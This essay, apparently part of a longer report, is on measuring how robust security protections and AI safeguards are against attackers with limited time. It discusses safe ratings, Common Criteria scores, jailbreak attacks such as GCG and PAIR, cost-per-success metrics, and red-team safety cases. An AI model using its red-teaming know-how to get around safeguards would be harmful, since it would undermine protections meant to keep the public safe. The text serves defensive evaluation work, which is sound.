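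We can't refute the claim that a protection is necessary for security, because we would have to find a system that is secure without it, and we can never observe that a system is secure. Adding a condition to the claim helps only if the condition is precise. Herley's example of an imprecise condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If the attacks fail, one can always reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

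"An attacker with unlimited time would break this model" has the same defect, because no number of failed attacks can refute it, though one success would confirm it. FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random attacks on Claude Fable 5 were compatible with 300,000 working ones in the same pool, and even after a million failures the pool could still have contained some. Only a proof can refute the claim, and only for the inputs and the attack set that the proof covers. Stating a budget makes the claim testable. For example, a prediction that a particular team will find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours is wrong if the team hasn't found one by then.

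The unlimited attacker is still useful, despite Herley's objection, for testing a designer's claim that a defence is sufficient, for example that it keeps a model's accuracy at 50% under any permitted attack. One successful attack can refute such a claim, and testers are more likely to find one if they are told to search without a time limit. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this process to science and mathematics as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos described them, in which theories and theorems improve through counterexamples.

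The objection does apply to anyone who concludes that the broken defence is useless, or that everyone needs a stronger one. Herley pointed out that, by this reasoning, any new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a protection, but no observation is ever a reason to drop one.

We could test the more modest claim that a protection improves security by comparing people who use it with people who don't. But finding no difference would prove little. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now, or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year and the protection halves that rate, a study would need nearly 50 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

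### What stronger defences cost

Protections that nobody can argue against tend to accumulate. For example, using a separate password for every account stops a breach at one site from spreading to others. But Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords (40 random bits each) would have to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which password goes with which account takes the other 525.

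Herley was less worried about one-time burdens. If a designer proves a protocol secure and the proof turns out to be unnecessary, that effort is wasted only once. Burdens that recur with every use are more serious, and robust models often have them.

Take the student and teacher networks that Melis and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255. The student had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, but it classified only 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, against the teacher's 73.55%. Suppose the worst, that every attack on the teacher succeeds, and let $q$ be the share of images that come from an attacker. The student makes fewer mistakes overall only if

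$$0.3584\,q>(0.7355-0.5369)(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 36%. Few systems face that many attacks. But if a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.55%. The choice therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, and a worst-case score contains neither. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about road signs: a classifier that resists tiny alterations but misreads more ordinary stop signs isn't obviously an improvement.

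For chatbots, the recurring problem is mostly wrongly refused requests. The refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers fell from about 44% to 0.05%. On a service with ten million ordinary requests a day, that would cut daily refusals from about 4.4 million to 5,000.

### Why past attackers may be a poor guide

Attackers who don't compute gradients may not need to. As long as old tricks get phishing pages past a detector, attackers have no reason to try anything more sophisticated. Herley noted that watching somebody type a password takes far more effort than guessing it or recording the keystrokes, but remains an option in some circumstances. If a defender blocks the easiest methods, attackers may well move on to the next easiest, so a record of past attacks mainly shows which methods were easy at the time.

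Attacking without gradients may not be much harder either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best.

Attackers also reuse each other's work, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its ten-minute jailbreak. If a researcher spends 200 hours developing a method and 1,000 people use it, the work comes to 12 minutes per user. The defender still has to withstand a method that took 200 hours to develop, even if a study of only those users would conclude, perhaps correctly, that attackers are lazy and unskilled.

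AI agents could change how much human work a persistent attack takes. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that a shortage of skilled people has protected most computer systems for more than a decade. An attack tailored to one target takes a lot of expert work. The attackers who stole data from the credit bureau Equifax needed months. Attackers have therefore concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same crude tools on thousands.

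Suppose that a tailored attack succeeds against one target in 100 and earns $5,000 when it does, or $50 per target on average. An expert whose time costs $500 per target would lose money, but an agent that costs $5 per target would make a profit of $45, and could still make a profit if it were less skilled than the expert. Zhuo and colleagues expect such agents to expose the many small and poorly maintained systems that weren't worth attacking before. They also think that refusals by commercial models won't prevent this, because attackers can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights.

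This is an argument about costs, not a count of actual attacks, and the attacker they describe wants money and still has a budget. But it weakens the case for defences that mainly use up an attacker's working hours. A defence that takes an expert 30 hours to break may deter very few people once an agent can do the same work cheaply. Query limits and account suspensions should remain more effective, since they restrict the agent as well.

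### Random faults

Engineers also use attacks to test systems that nobody is attacking. A model that withstands every change in an attack set also withstands any random change drawn from that set, but a successful attack may have found a change that random noise would almost never produce.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial changes with random ones in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and found small adversarial changes that caused misclassification for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 0.17% of the images were misclassified even once. With changes up to ten times as large, the share rose to about 41%.

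Geometry explains most of this. Each image has 3,072 values, so typically only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of a random change's length lies along the direction of the shortest attack. If the boundary between the two classes were flat, a random change ten times as long as the shortest attack would cross it about once in 70 million tries. Sutton and colleagues saw failures far more often than that, so the real boundaries can't be flat, but random testing was still a very poor way to find the weaknesses. Training on noisy images left the networks about as vulnerable to attack as before and made them considerably less accurate.

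In January 2026, Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a way to measure how far a successful attack is from random noise. It starts with the change $\delta$ that an attack has found and its direction $v$. It then draws random noise that leans towards $v$, scales it to the same size as $\delta$, and records how often the model gets the answer wrong:

$$R(\kappa)=\Pr\big[\text{the model misclassifies } x+\eta\big],\qquad \eta\ \text{is}\ \mathcal{N}(\kappa v, I)\ \text{scaled to the size of}\ \delta.$$

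The parameter $\kappa$ sets how strongly the noise is biased toward the attack. At zero, the noise has no preferred direction, and as $\kappa$ grows, it turns into the attack itself. If the model often fails at a low $\kappa$, the attack has found a broad weak region that noise might plausibly hit. If it fails only at a high $\kappa$, the region is very narrow.

Rossolini used the fourth root of the number of input values as a reference point. For ImageNet photographs this is just under 20, at which only about 5% of the noise's length, before scaling, lies along the attack's direction. The experiments covered four networks and 2,000 photographs. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet-50, with changes of up to 8/255:

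| Attack | Attack success rate | Average failure rate at the reference κ | κ needed for a 25% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Gradient attack, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| Gradient attack, 1 step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

The 20-step attack fooled the network on every photograph, but noise biased slightly in the same direction fooled it only 3.1% of the time. The other three networks gave similar results. The single-step attack, which researchers usually dismiss as weak, found much broader weak regions. Rossolini's attack is designed to find such regions by averaging the gradient over many noisy versions of the current change. A tester studying accidents may therefore learn more from a cruder attack than from the most thorough one.

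Rossolini also tested random noise, with up to 700,000 samples per image, and counted an image as a failure if any sample fooled the network. The attacks fooled it on far more images than the noise did, except when ε was large. By the rule of three, an image with no failures in 700,000 samples could still fail about four times in a million. That may be too often for a system that processes millions of images a day.

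At low values of $\kappa$, most of the high-risk photographs were ones the network was already unsure about. A model's confidence may help identify which inputs are vulnerable to noise, even though it is a poor guide to whether an attacker can fool the model.

The reference value of $\kappa$ is a practical choice, and a different one would change the percentages. A larger limitation is that accidents often look nothing like pixel noise. Gilmer and colleagues mentioned stop signs blown over by the wind, junctions where somebody forgot to put one up, and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. None of these is within 8/255 of a normal photograph of a stop sign, so neither an attack nor random noise at that limit would reveal how the model handles them. A self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign however robust its classifier is.

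## How results under a limited budget are reported

A burglar with unlimited time can open any safe, so safe makers advertise how many minutes a safe held out against skilled people with a fixed set of tools. Evaluators of computer security products similarly use a points score. In both cases, the published result includes the attacker's limits.

### Minutes against a safe

In its standard UL 687, the American testing company UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15, TRTL-30X6 and TXTL-60X6. The letters give the attacker's equipment: TL means tools, TR adds a torch, and TX adds a torch and explosives. The number after the letters gives the length of the attack in minutes, and X6 means the testers may attack all six sides. A TL-15 test covers only the door and front face.

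American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the TL-15 test. Two skilled testers use tools including grinding points, carbide drills up to half an inch wide and devices that apply pressure. The safe passes if, in 15 minutes, they neither open it nor make a hole of six square inches (about 2¾ inches across if round). The TL-30 test lasts twice as long and also allows abrasive cutting wheels and power saws, so it is harder to pass than the extra time alone would make it.

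The clock runs only while a tool touches the safe. A real burglary takes far longer, as the dealer Safe and Vault Store points out, because burglars stop and start and change tools. Preparation isn't timed either. According to the dealer, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. Bernstein and Lange objected to definitions of cipher security that left out the work of finding an attack. Leaving out preparation does less harm here, because the testers can actually do it, and a burglar without blueprints would probably need more time.

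A buyer learns only that one pair of experts failed, and another pair might have known a better place to drill. The rating is still useful because an owner can often limit how long a burglar has. If an alarm brings a guard within 20 minutes, a safe that resisted the experts for 30 is a sensible choice. A company that hosts a chatbot can similarly limit an attacker's time by suspending suspicious accounts, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded the model.

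The class on a door's label stays the same while tools improve. A door that resisted saws from 1990 for half an hour may not last as long against today's, so an owner should know the year of the test as well as the class.

### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Their evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology* (version 3.1), assigns points to an attack for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment, with more points meaning a harder attack.

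Take an invented encryption device for office networks. An expert finds a way to extract its key, which takes three weeks, several days with the device, specialised measuring equipment, and design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The expert then publishes the method:

| Factor | When the expert found the attack | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
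| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | Four days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Several days | 4 | Several days | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 21 | | 12 |

The manual divides the totals into bands. A product whose easiest attack scores 20 to 24 resists attackers of "moderate" potential. At 14 to 19 it resists only "enhanced-basic" attackers, and at 10 to 13 only "basic" ones. Below 10 it doesn't resist even those. The device therefore drops two levels when the expert publishes, although the device itself hasn't changed.

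The result depends only on the easiest attack. If the evaluators also found an attack that scored 5, the device would fail no matter how hard the first attack was. This applies the 2019 guide's worst-case rule to the attacker's effort instead of to the damage.

Adding up points is crude. Taking two months instead of one adds three points, and so does needing a proficient attacker instead of a layman, but it's hard to believe that these are always equally big obstacles. The same total can also describe very different attackers, such as a patient amateur and a hurried expert. The smart-card industry's version of the table scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores, so an evaluator can see which part contributes more to the total. Separate scores would help with jailbreaks too, since many users can repeat what one person found.

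A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in the configuration the evaluators tested. Certificates on the international list of certified products move to an archive after five years unless somebody extends them. An attack score can fall from 21 to 12 in an afternoon, so five years is a long time to rely on one, but buyers at least have a date after which the certificate needs another look.

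### What to print beside a robustness figure

Carlini and colleagues wanted evaluators to describe every attack they ran, including the number of steps, all the other settings and how those settings were chosen. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a figure of "60% under attack" came from ten steps or ten thousand. Carlini and colleagues also preferred a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates that nobody had adapted to the defence.

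They also asked for the code and the trained model. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences from the 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A tester on a fixed budget who has to rebuild the system first has less left for the attack.

Evaluators were also asked to report a curve of accuracy against the perturbation limit ε. Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, and these produce the whole curve in one run. If five images first fail at changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 12/255, the accuracy is 60% at a limit of 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. Other attacks maximize the model's error within a fixed ε, so the evaluator has to repeat them at several limits. The curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero, so that readers who expect larger or smaller changes than the evaluator did can find the accuracy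 that applies to them.

The worst result should be counted image by image, an approach that Goodfellow had also recommended. Let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it's wrong. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\;c(a,x)\qquad\text{and not}\qquad\min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;c(a,x).$$

The second expression picks the single most successful attack, while the first lets the attacker use a different attack on each image. Consider two defences, each tested on 1,000 images with attacks X and Y. On defence A, X fools the model on the first 500 images and Y on the other 500. On defence B, both attacks fool it on the same 500:

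| | Accuracy under X | Accuracy under Y | Worst result per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Defence B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A paper that printed only the first two columns would make the defences look equal, and readers would take 50% as the worst case for both. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the single worst attack often gives a figure very close to the per-image one. But the per-image count requires no further attack runs, so there is little reason to leave it out.

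Counting this way also settles the common case in which one defence does better against attack X and the other against attack Y. The comparison is fair only if both defences faced the same threat model, and it should use the latest figures. If a defence's designers reported 99% and somebody later cut that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%, because the original result was wrong.

### Scores that include the attacker's costs

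For language models, an attack success rate usually comes with a limit on effort, such as 20 conversation turns or 250 search steps. Two proposals from 2026 combine success and effort into one number.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for a success that took many calls to the target model. They argue that each call is another chance for the developer to notice the attack. If request $i$ succeeded after $K_i$ calls beyond the first, with at most $N$ allowed, its score is

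$$Z_i=1-c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2,$$

and a failure scores zero. Averaging over the requests gives the discounted success rate. In their experiments $c$ was 0.2, so even a success that used up the whole budget scored 0.8.

They tried this on three small open models. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and here it ran for 250 steps. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each reply, for up to 20 rounds:

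| Target | GCG, plain | GCG, discounted | PAIR, plain | PAIR, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR's discounted rate is exactly 80% of its plain rate on all three models. The formula gives that result only if every success was counted as using the whole budget, so PAIR's discounted rate provides no information beyond its plain rate. Menon and Cheng suggest that the discount lowers PAIR's rate more than GCG's because a PAIR round uses more resources than a GCG step, but the formula doesn't account for the resources used per round.

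The figures also imply that each attack had its own $N$. Twenty rounds of PAIR therefore carried the same penalty as 250 steps of GCG, although a monitoring system would have had far fewer chances to notice PAIR. If $N$ had been 250 for both, a PAIR success after 20 calls would have lost about 0.001 of its score, and the rate on Zephyr would have stayed at about 60%.

With $c=1$, a success on the last permitted call would score zero, the same as a failure. That might suit a service that reliably catches attackers by then, but it would be badly misleading for a model that people can run on their own computers. Menon and Cheng sensibly recommend publishing the plain rate alongside the discounted one.

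Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a price instead. Their defence trains a model to work out where a conversation is heading before it answers. To measure how much harder this makes an attack, they divide the average effort per request by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{average effort per request}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

Dividing by the same figure for the undefended model gives the Defense Robustness Index. TRACE scored between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack.

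The index of 122 comes from an attack called ICON, tried on 120 harmful requests. It succeeded on 104 of them (86.7%) without the defence and two (1.7%) with it. An earlier training stage of the defence allowed three successes and had an index of 83, so a single jailbreak accounts for most of the difference between 83 and 122. A 95% confidence interval for two successes in 120 requests is about 0.2% to 5.9%. If the average effort stayed the same, the index could be anywhere from about 35 to about 1,000.

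### A cheap break inside an average

Averages can also conceal the thing that an attacker most wants to know. Imagine 100 harmful requests and a limit of 20 turns for each. The first defence gives in on the first turn for five of the requests and never gives in on the others. The second gives in for five requests too, but only on the twentieth turn. If failures count as 20 turns, the cost per success is

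$$\frac{(5\times1+95\times20)/100}{0.05}=381\text{ turns}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20}{0.05}=400\text{ turns}.$$

The two prices differ by only 5%, although one defence has five requests that anyone can get answered on the first try. The discounted success rates, with $c = 0.2$, are 5% and 4%, so they barely show this weakness either.

The average number of turns per success also depends on how long the tester keeps trying requests that fail. Raising the limit from 20 turns to 100 would increase the first defence's average from 381 to 1,901 if no further requests succeeded, even though the same five requests would still get through. Miah and colleagues also count each failure as having used the full limit for two of their seven attacks.

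The figure of 381 turns applies to an attacker who picks requests blindly and always continues to the limit, but one who has read online which five requests work needs only one turn. A report should therefore give the fewest turns that produced a success and the number of successes at each level of effort, and can add the average afterwards.

Miah and colleagues published results in this form for one attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

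| | Success within 3 attempts | Within 5 | Within 10 | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 3.5 |
| With the defence | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 8.0 |

About one request in nine succeeded within three attempts, and the success rate was still rising quickly when the test stopped at ten. The average of eight attempts shows neither fact. Menon and Cheng cite another 2026 paper, *Risk Under Pressure*, that draws such curves with the attacker's computation on the horizontal axis. A curve takes up more space than a single number, but it shows early breaks.

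### From red-team hours to risk

A developer who knows that safeguards delay an attacker by 70 days still has to decide whether 70 days is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm.

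The developer first asks experts for a set of harmful requests that a beginner would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers. The developer records how many requests each red team member has gotten answered after a given time, and grades every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards).

Some safeguards need separate tests. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, its members would spend their time opening new ones. Instead, they keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get one past the identity checks, and experts adjust this figure for methods that the testers can't legally use.

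The combined curve gives $E(r)$, the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting $r$ requests answered. A model without safeguards would answer $Q$ requests a day, so the same work would take $r/Q$ days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker ends up equally likely to succeed, only later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

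Here $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards. Many people would give up before then. If $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to continue, $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ the damage from a success, the expected yearly damage is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The published formula for the second case contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, apparently a misprint for the chance of success without AI.)

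Some invented numbers show how this works. Let there be ten attempts a year, each doing $1 billion of damage if it succeeds. An attacker who gets 100 requests answered has a 10% chance of success, and anyone else has 1%. Without safeguards, 100 answers take 50 days, and 40% of attackers would persist that long. The red team finds that the safeguards add 70 days, and only 5% would persist for 120:

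| | Days for 100 answers | Attackers who persist | Expected yearly damage | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | $100 million | – |
| No safeguards | 50 | 40% | $460 million | $360 million |
| Safeguards | 120 | 5% | $145 million | $45 million |
| Safeguards with a 10-day route that the red team missed | 60 | 35% | $415 million | $315 million |

If the developer's limit is $100 million of added damage, the assistant passes in the third row and fails badly in the fourth. An overlooked attack matters here because it shortens the work enough that many more people would be willing to do it. Shortening it from 70 days to 65 would hardly change the result.

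### Where the attacker comes in

The attacker in this safety case is very different from the one in the 2019 guide. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks' work. The calculation can support the overall claim only if experts agree that novices are the only people the assistant could help enough to matter. The model does not cover a well-funded group with its own specialists.

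The safety case requires the red team to be more competent on average than these novices, to have resources and information at least as good, and to have good reasons to try hard. Contractors get a bonus for breaking the safeguards and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. They hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a release and might prefer not to find anything.

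An average is a weak basis for comparison when the red team has a dozen people and there may be thousands of attackers, because one novice who finds a jailbreak by luck can publish it. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release, with money to buy jailbreaks on the black market, and require the developer to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, the risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a month's delay was acceptable.

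That result depends on slow attackers, because an attempt that takes months gives the developer time to react. An attempt that needs only a few days of help doesn't allow that time, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. Their simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This seems doubtful, since news of an easy method may well attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

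The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from requests beyond a fixed number a day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. They also warn against overdoing this, because a model that always predicts disaster doesn't help developers decide what to release. The British AI Security Institute, which helped to write Clymer and colleagues' paper, describes a safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as an ongoing process that developers have to revisit as attackers and models change.

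### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance likewise starts from particular attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* ask developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent, and the institute considers it valuable to add "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether this is all enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence, and would like developers to publish their justification, with sensitive parts removed if needed.

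NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with "those of a relevant threat actor". If the red team has less, the developer should compensate by making the task easier, for example by giving the team more access to the model or splitting a hard task into parts. The red team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. For each exercise, the developer should record the team's composition and expertise, and "the resources, level of access, and time available to the red team".

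NIST acknowledges that a developer may be unable to simulate an attacker's time and resources accurately, and suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the model may actually pose in use. The margin can allow for the "additional time, resources, and knowledge that malicious actors may have", and should be larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. The draft doesn't say how large the margin should be. If a red team needed 40 hours, a developer could claim to have left a margin by planning for attackers who need 20 hours or for attackers who need two.

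The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to testing a model with at least as much skill at drawing out its capabilities as the relevant misusers would have. Signatories must also leave a safety margin to account for weak evaluations and for safeguards that attackers might get around. When they explain to the EU's AI Office why a model is safe enough to release, they must include the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

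These texts call for evaluators to assume a realistic attacker, rather than one with unlimited time, and to add a margin for what the test may have missed. The description of the attacker matters much more here than under the 2019 rule, because a developer who assumes a weak attacker can pass an honest test.

They also leave companies free to report in different ways. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It calls for standard figures on how easily people can bypass safeguards, how well the model performs after a bypass, and how often it refuses harmless requests. It recommends reporting these figures for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards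 in an app and on a developer platform.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several such results. Such a level could hide an attack that succeeds with little effort, just as an average does. The Common Criteria avoid this by basing the rating on the easiest successful attack, and a safeguard level could do the same.

### A model report

A report on a limited test can be short. This one is for an invented image classifier that an online marketplace uses to reject photographs of weapons:

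| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, as used for uploads from the public. Correct on 94.0% of 1,000 randomly chosen weapon photographs when nobody alters them |
| Attack set | Every pixel value may change by up to 2/255. The attacker knows the model and its defences |
| Proved lower bound | 61.0%, for the arithmetic and hardware of the marketplace's own servers |
| Best attack found | Leaves 70.5%, counting a photograph as lost if any attack succeeded on it |
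| Effort and skill | Two testers, one of whom has published attacks on image classifiers. 120 hours of design and 900 GPU-hours of computation |
| Accuracy against budget | 83.0% after 1 GPU-hour, 76.0% after 10, 71.0% after 100 and 70.5% after 900. A new attack, first run after 10 GPU-hours, caused most of the later fall |
| Not tried | Attacks written by AI agents, searches without gradients, cropping, and photographing a printed copy |
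| Lapses | When the model, its image processing or its servers change, when somebody publishes a stronger attack on a similar model, or on 1 June 2027 at the latest |

Without a stated attack set, nobody could tell what counts as a successful attack. A seller who got a cropped picture of a pistol past the classifier might think the 61.0% figure was false, and the marketplace could answer any failure by saying it had never meant to cover that case.

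If the proved lower bound were missing, readers would probably treat the 70.5% as guaranteed, which overstates the guarantee by 95 photographs in every 1,000. For a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone, the correct entry for the proved lower bound is usually "none". Writing "none" is better than leaving the line out, because readers may otherwise take the attack result as the bound.

Leaving out the best attack result would cause the opposite mistake. Readers would know that accuracy is at least 61.0% but not that it's at most 70.5%, and might hope for something close to 94.0%. The entry also needs to state whether an input counts as broken when any of the attacks succeeds, or only when the single most successful attack does. Under the second rule the figure might be 74%, and an attacker who tried every attack would do better than that figure suggests.

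The line on effort and skill lets readers tell a serious failed attempt to break the model from a casual one. The same 70.5% would mean much less if a student had run a standard program overnight. The line should include design time as well as computing time, because somebody who downloads the finished attack doesn't have to spend 120 hours designing it.

Without the budget curve, a reader couldn't tell whether accuracy was still falling when the compute budget ran out. In this case it had nearly stopped falling, though the note about the new attack suggests that another one could lower it again. The curve also shows that most of the damage occurs in the first 10 GPU-hours, so a defence that only slowed the attack during the last 800 would be of little use.

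A list of untried attacks shows the next tester where to begin. Without one, people tend to assume that the testers tried everything sensible and that it failed. The list can't be complete, because it contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, but an embarrassing omission can still prompt more testing. For example, a manager who reads that nobody photographed a printed copy may well ask for that test, which takes an afternoon.

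Unless the result has a date and conditions under which it lapses, the marketplace could still be quoting it after replacing the model. The marketplace also can't count on outsiders to correct the error. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-test earlier defences.

A change to the system can invalidate both bounds at once, but the passage of time alone can't, because a correct proof stays correct and a photograph that fooled version 3.2 will always fool version 3.2. The effort figures can go out of date even if the system stays the same. If the classifier and its servers are unchanged on 2 June 2027, its worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 photographs will still lie between 61.0% and 70.5%, but by then an attacker may need far less than 120 hours and 900 GPU-hours to cut accuracy to 70.5%.
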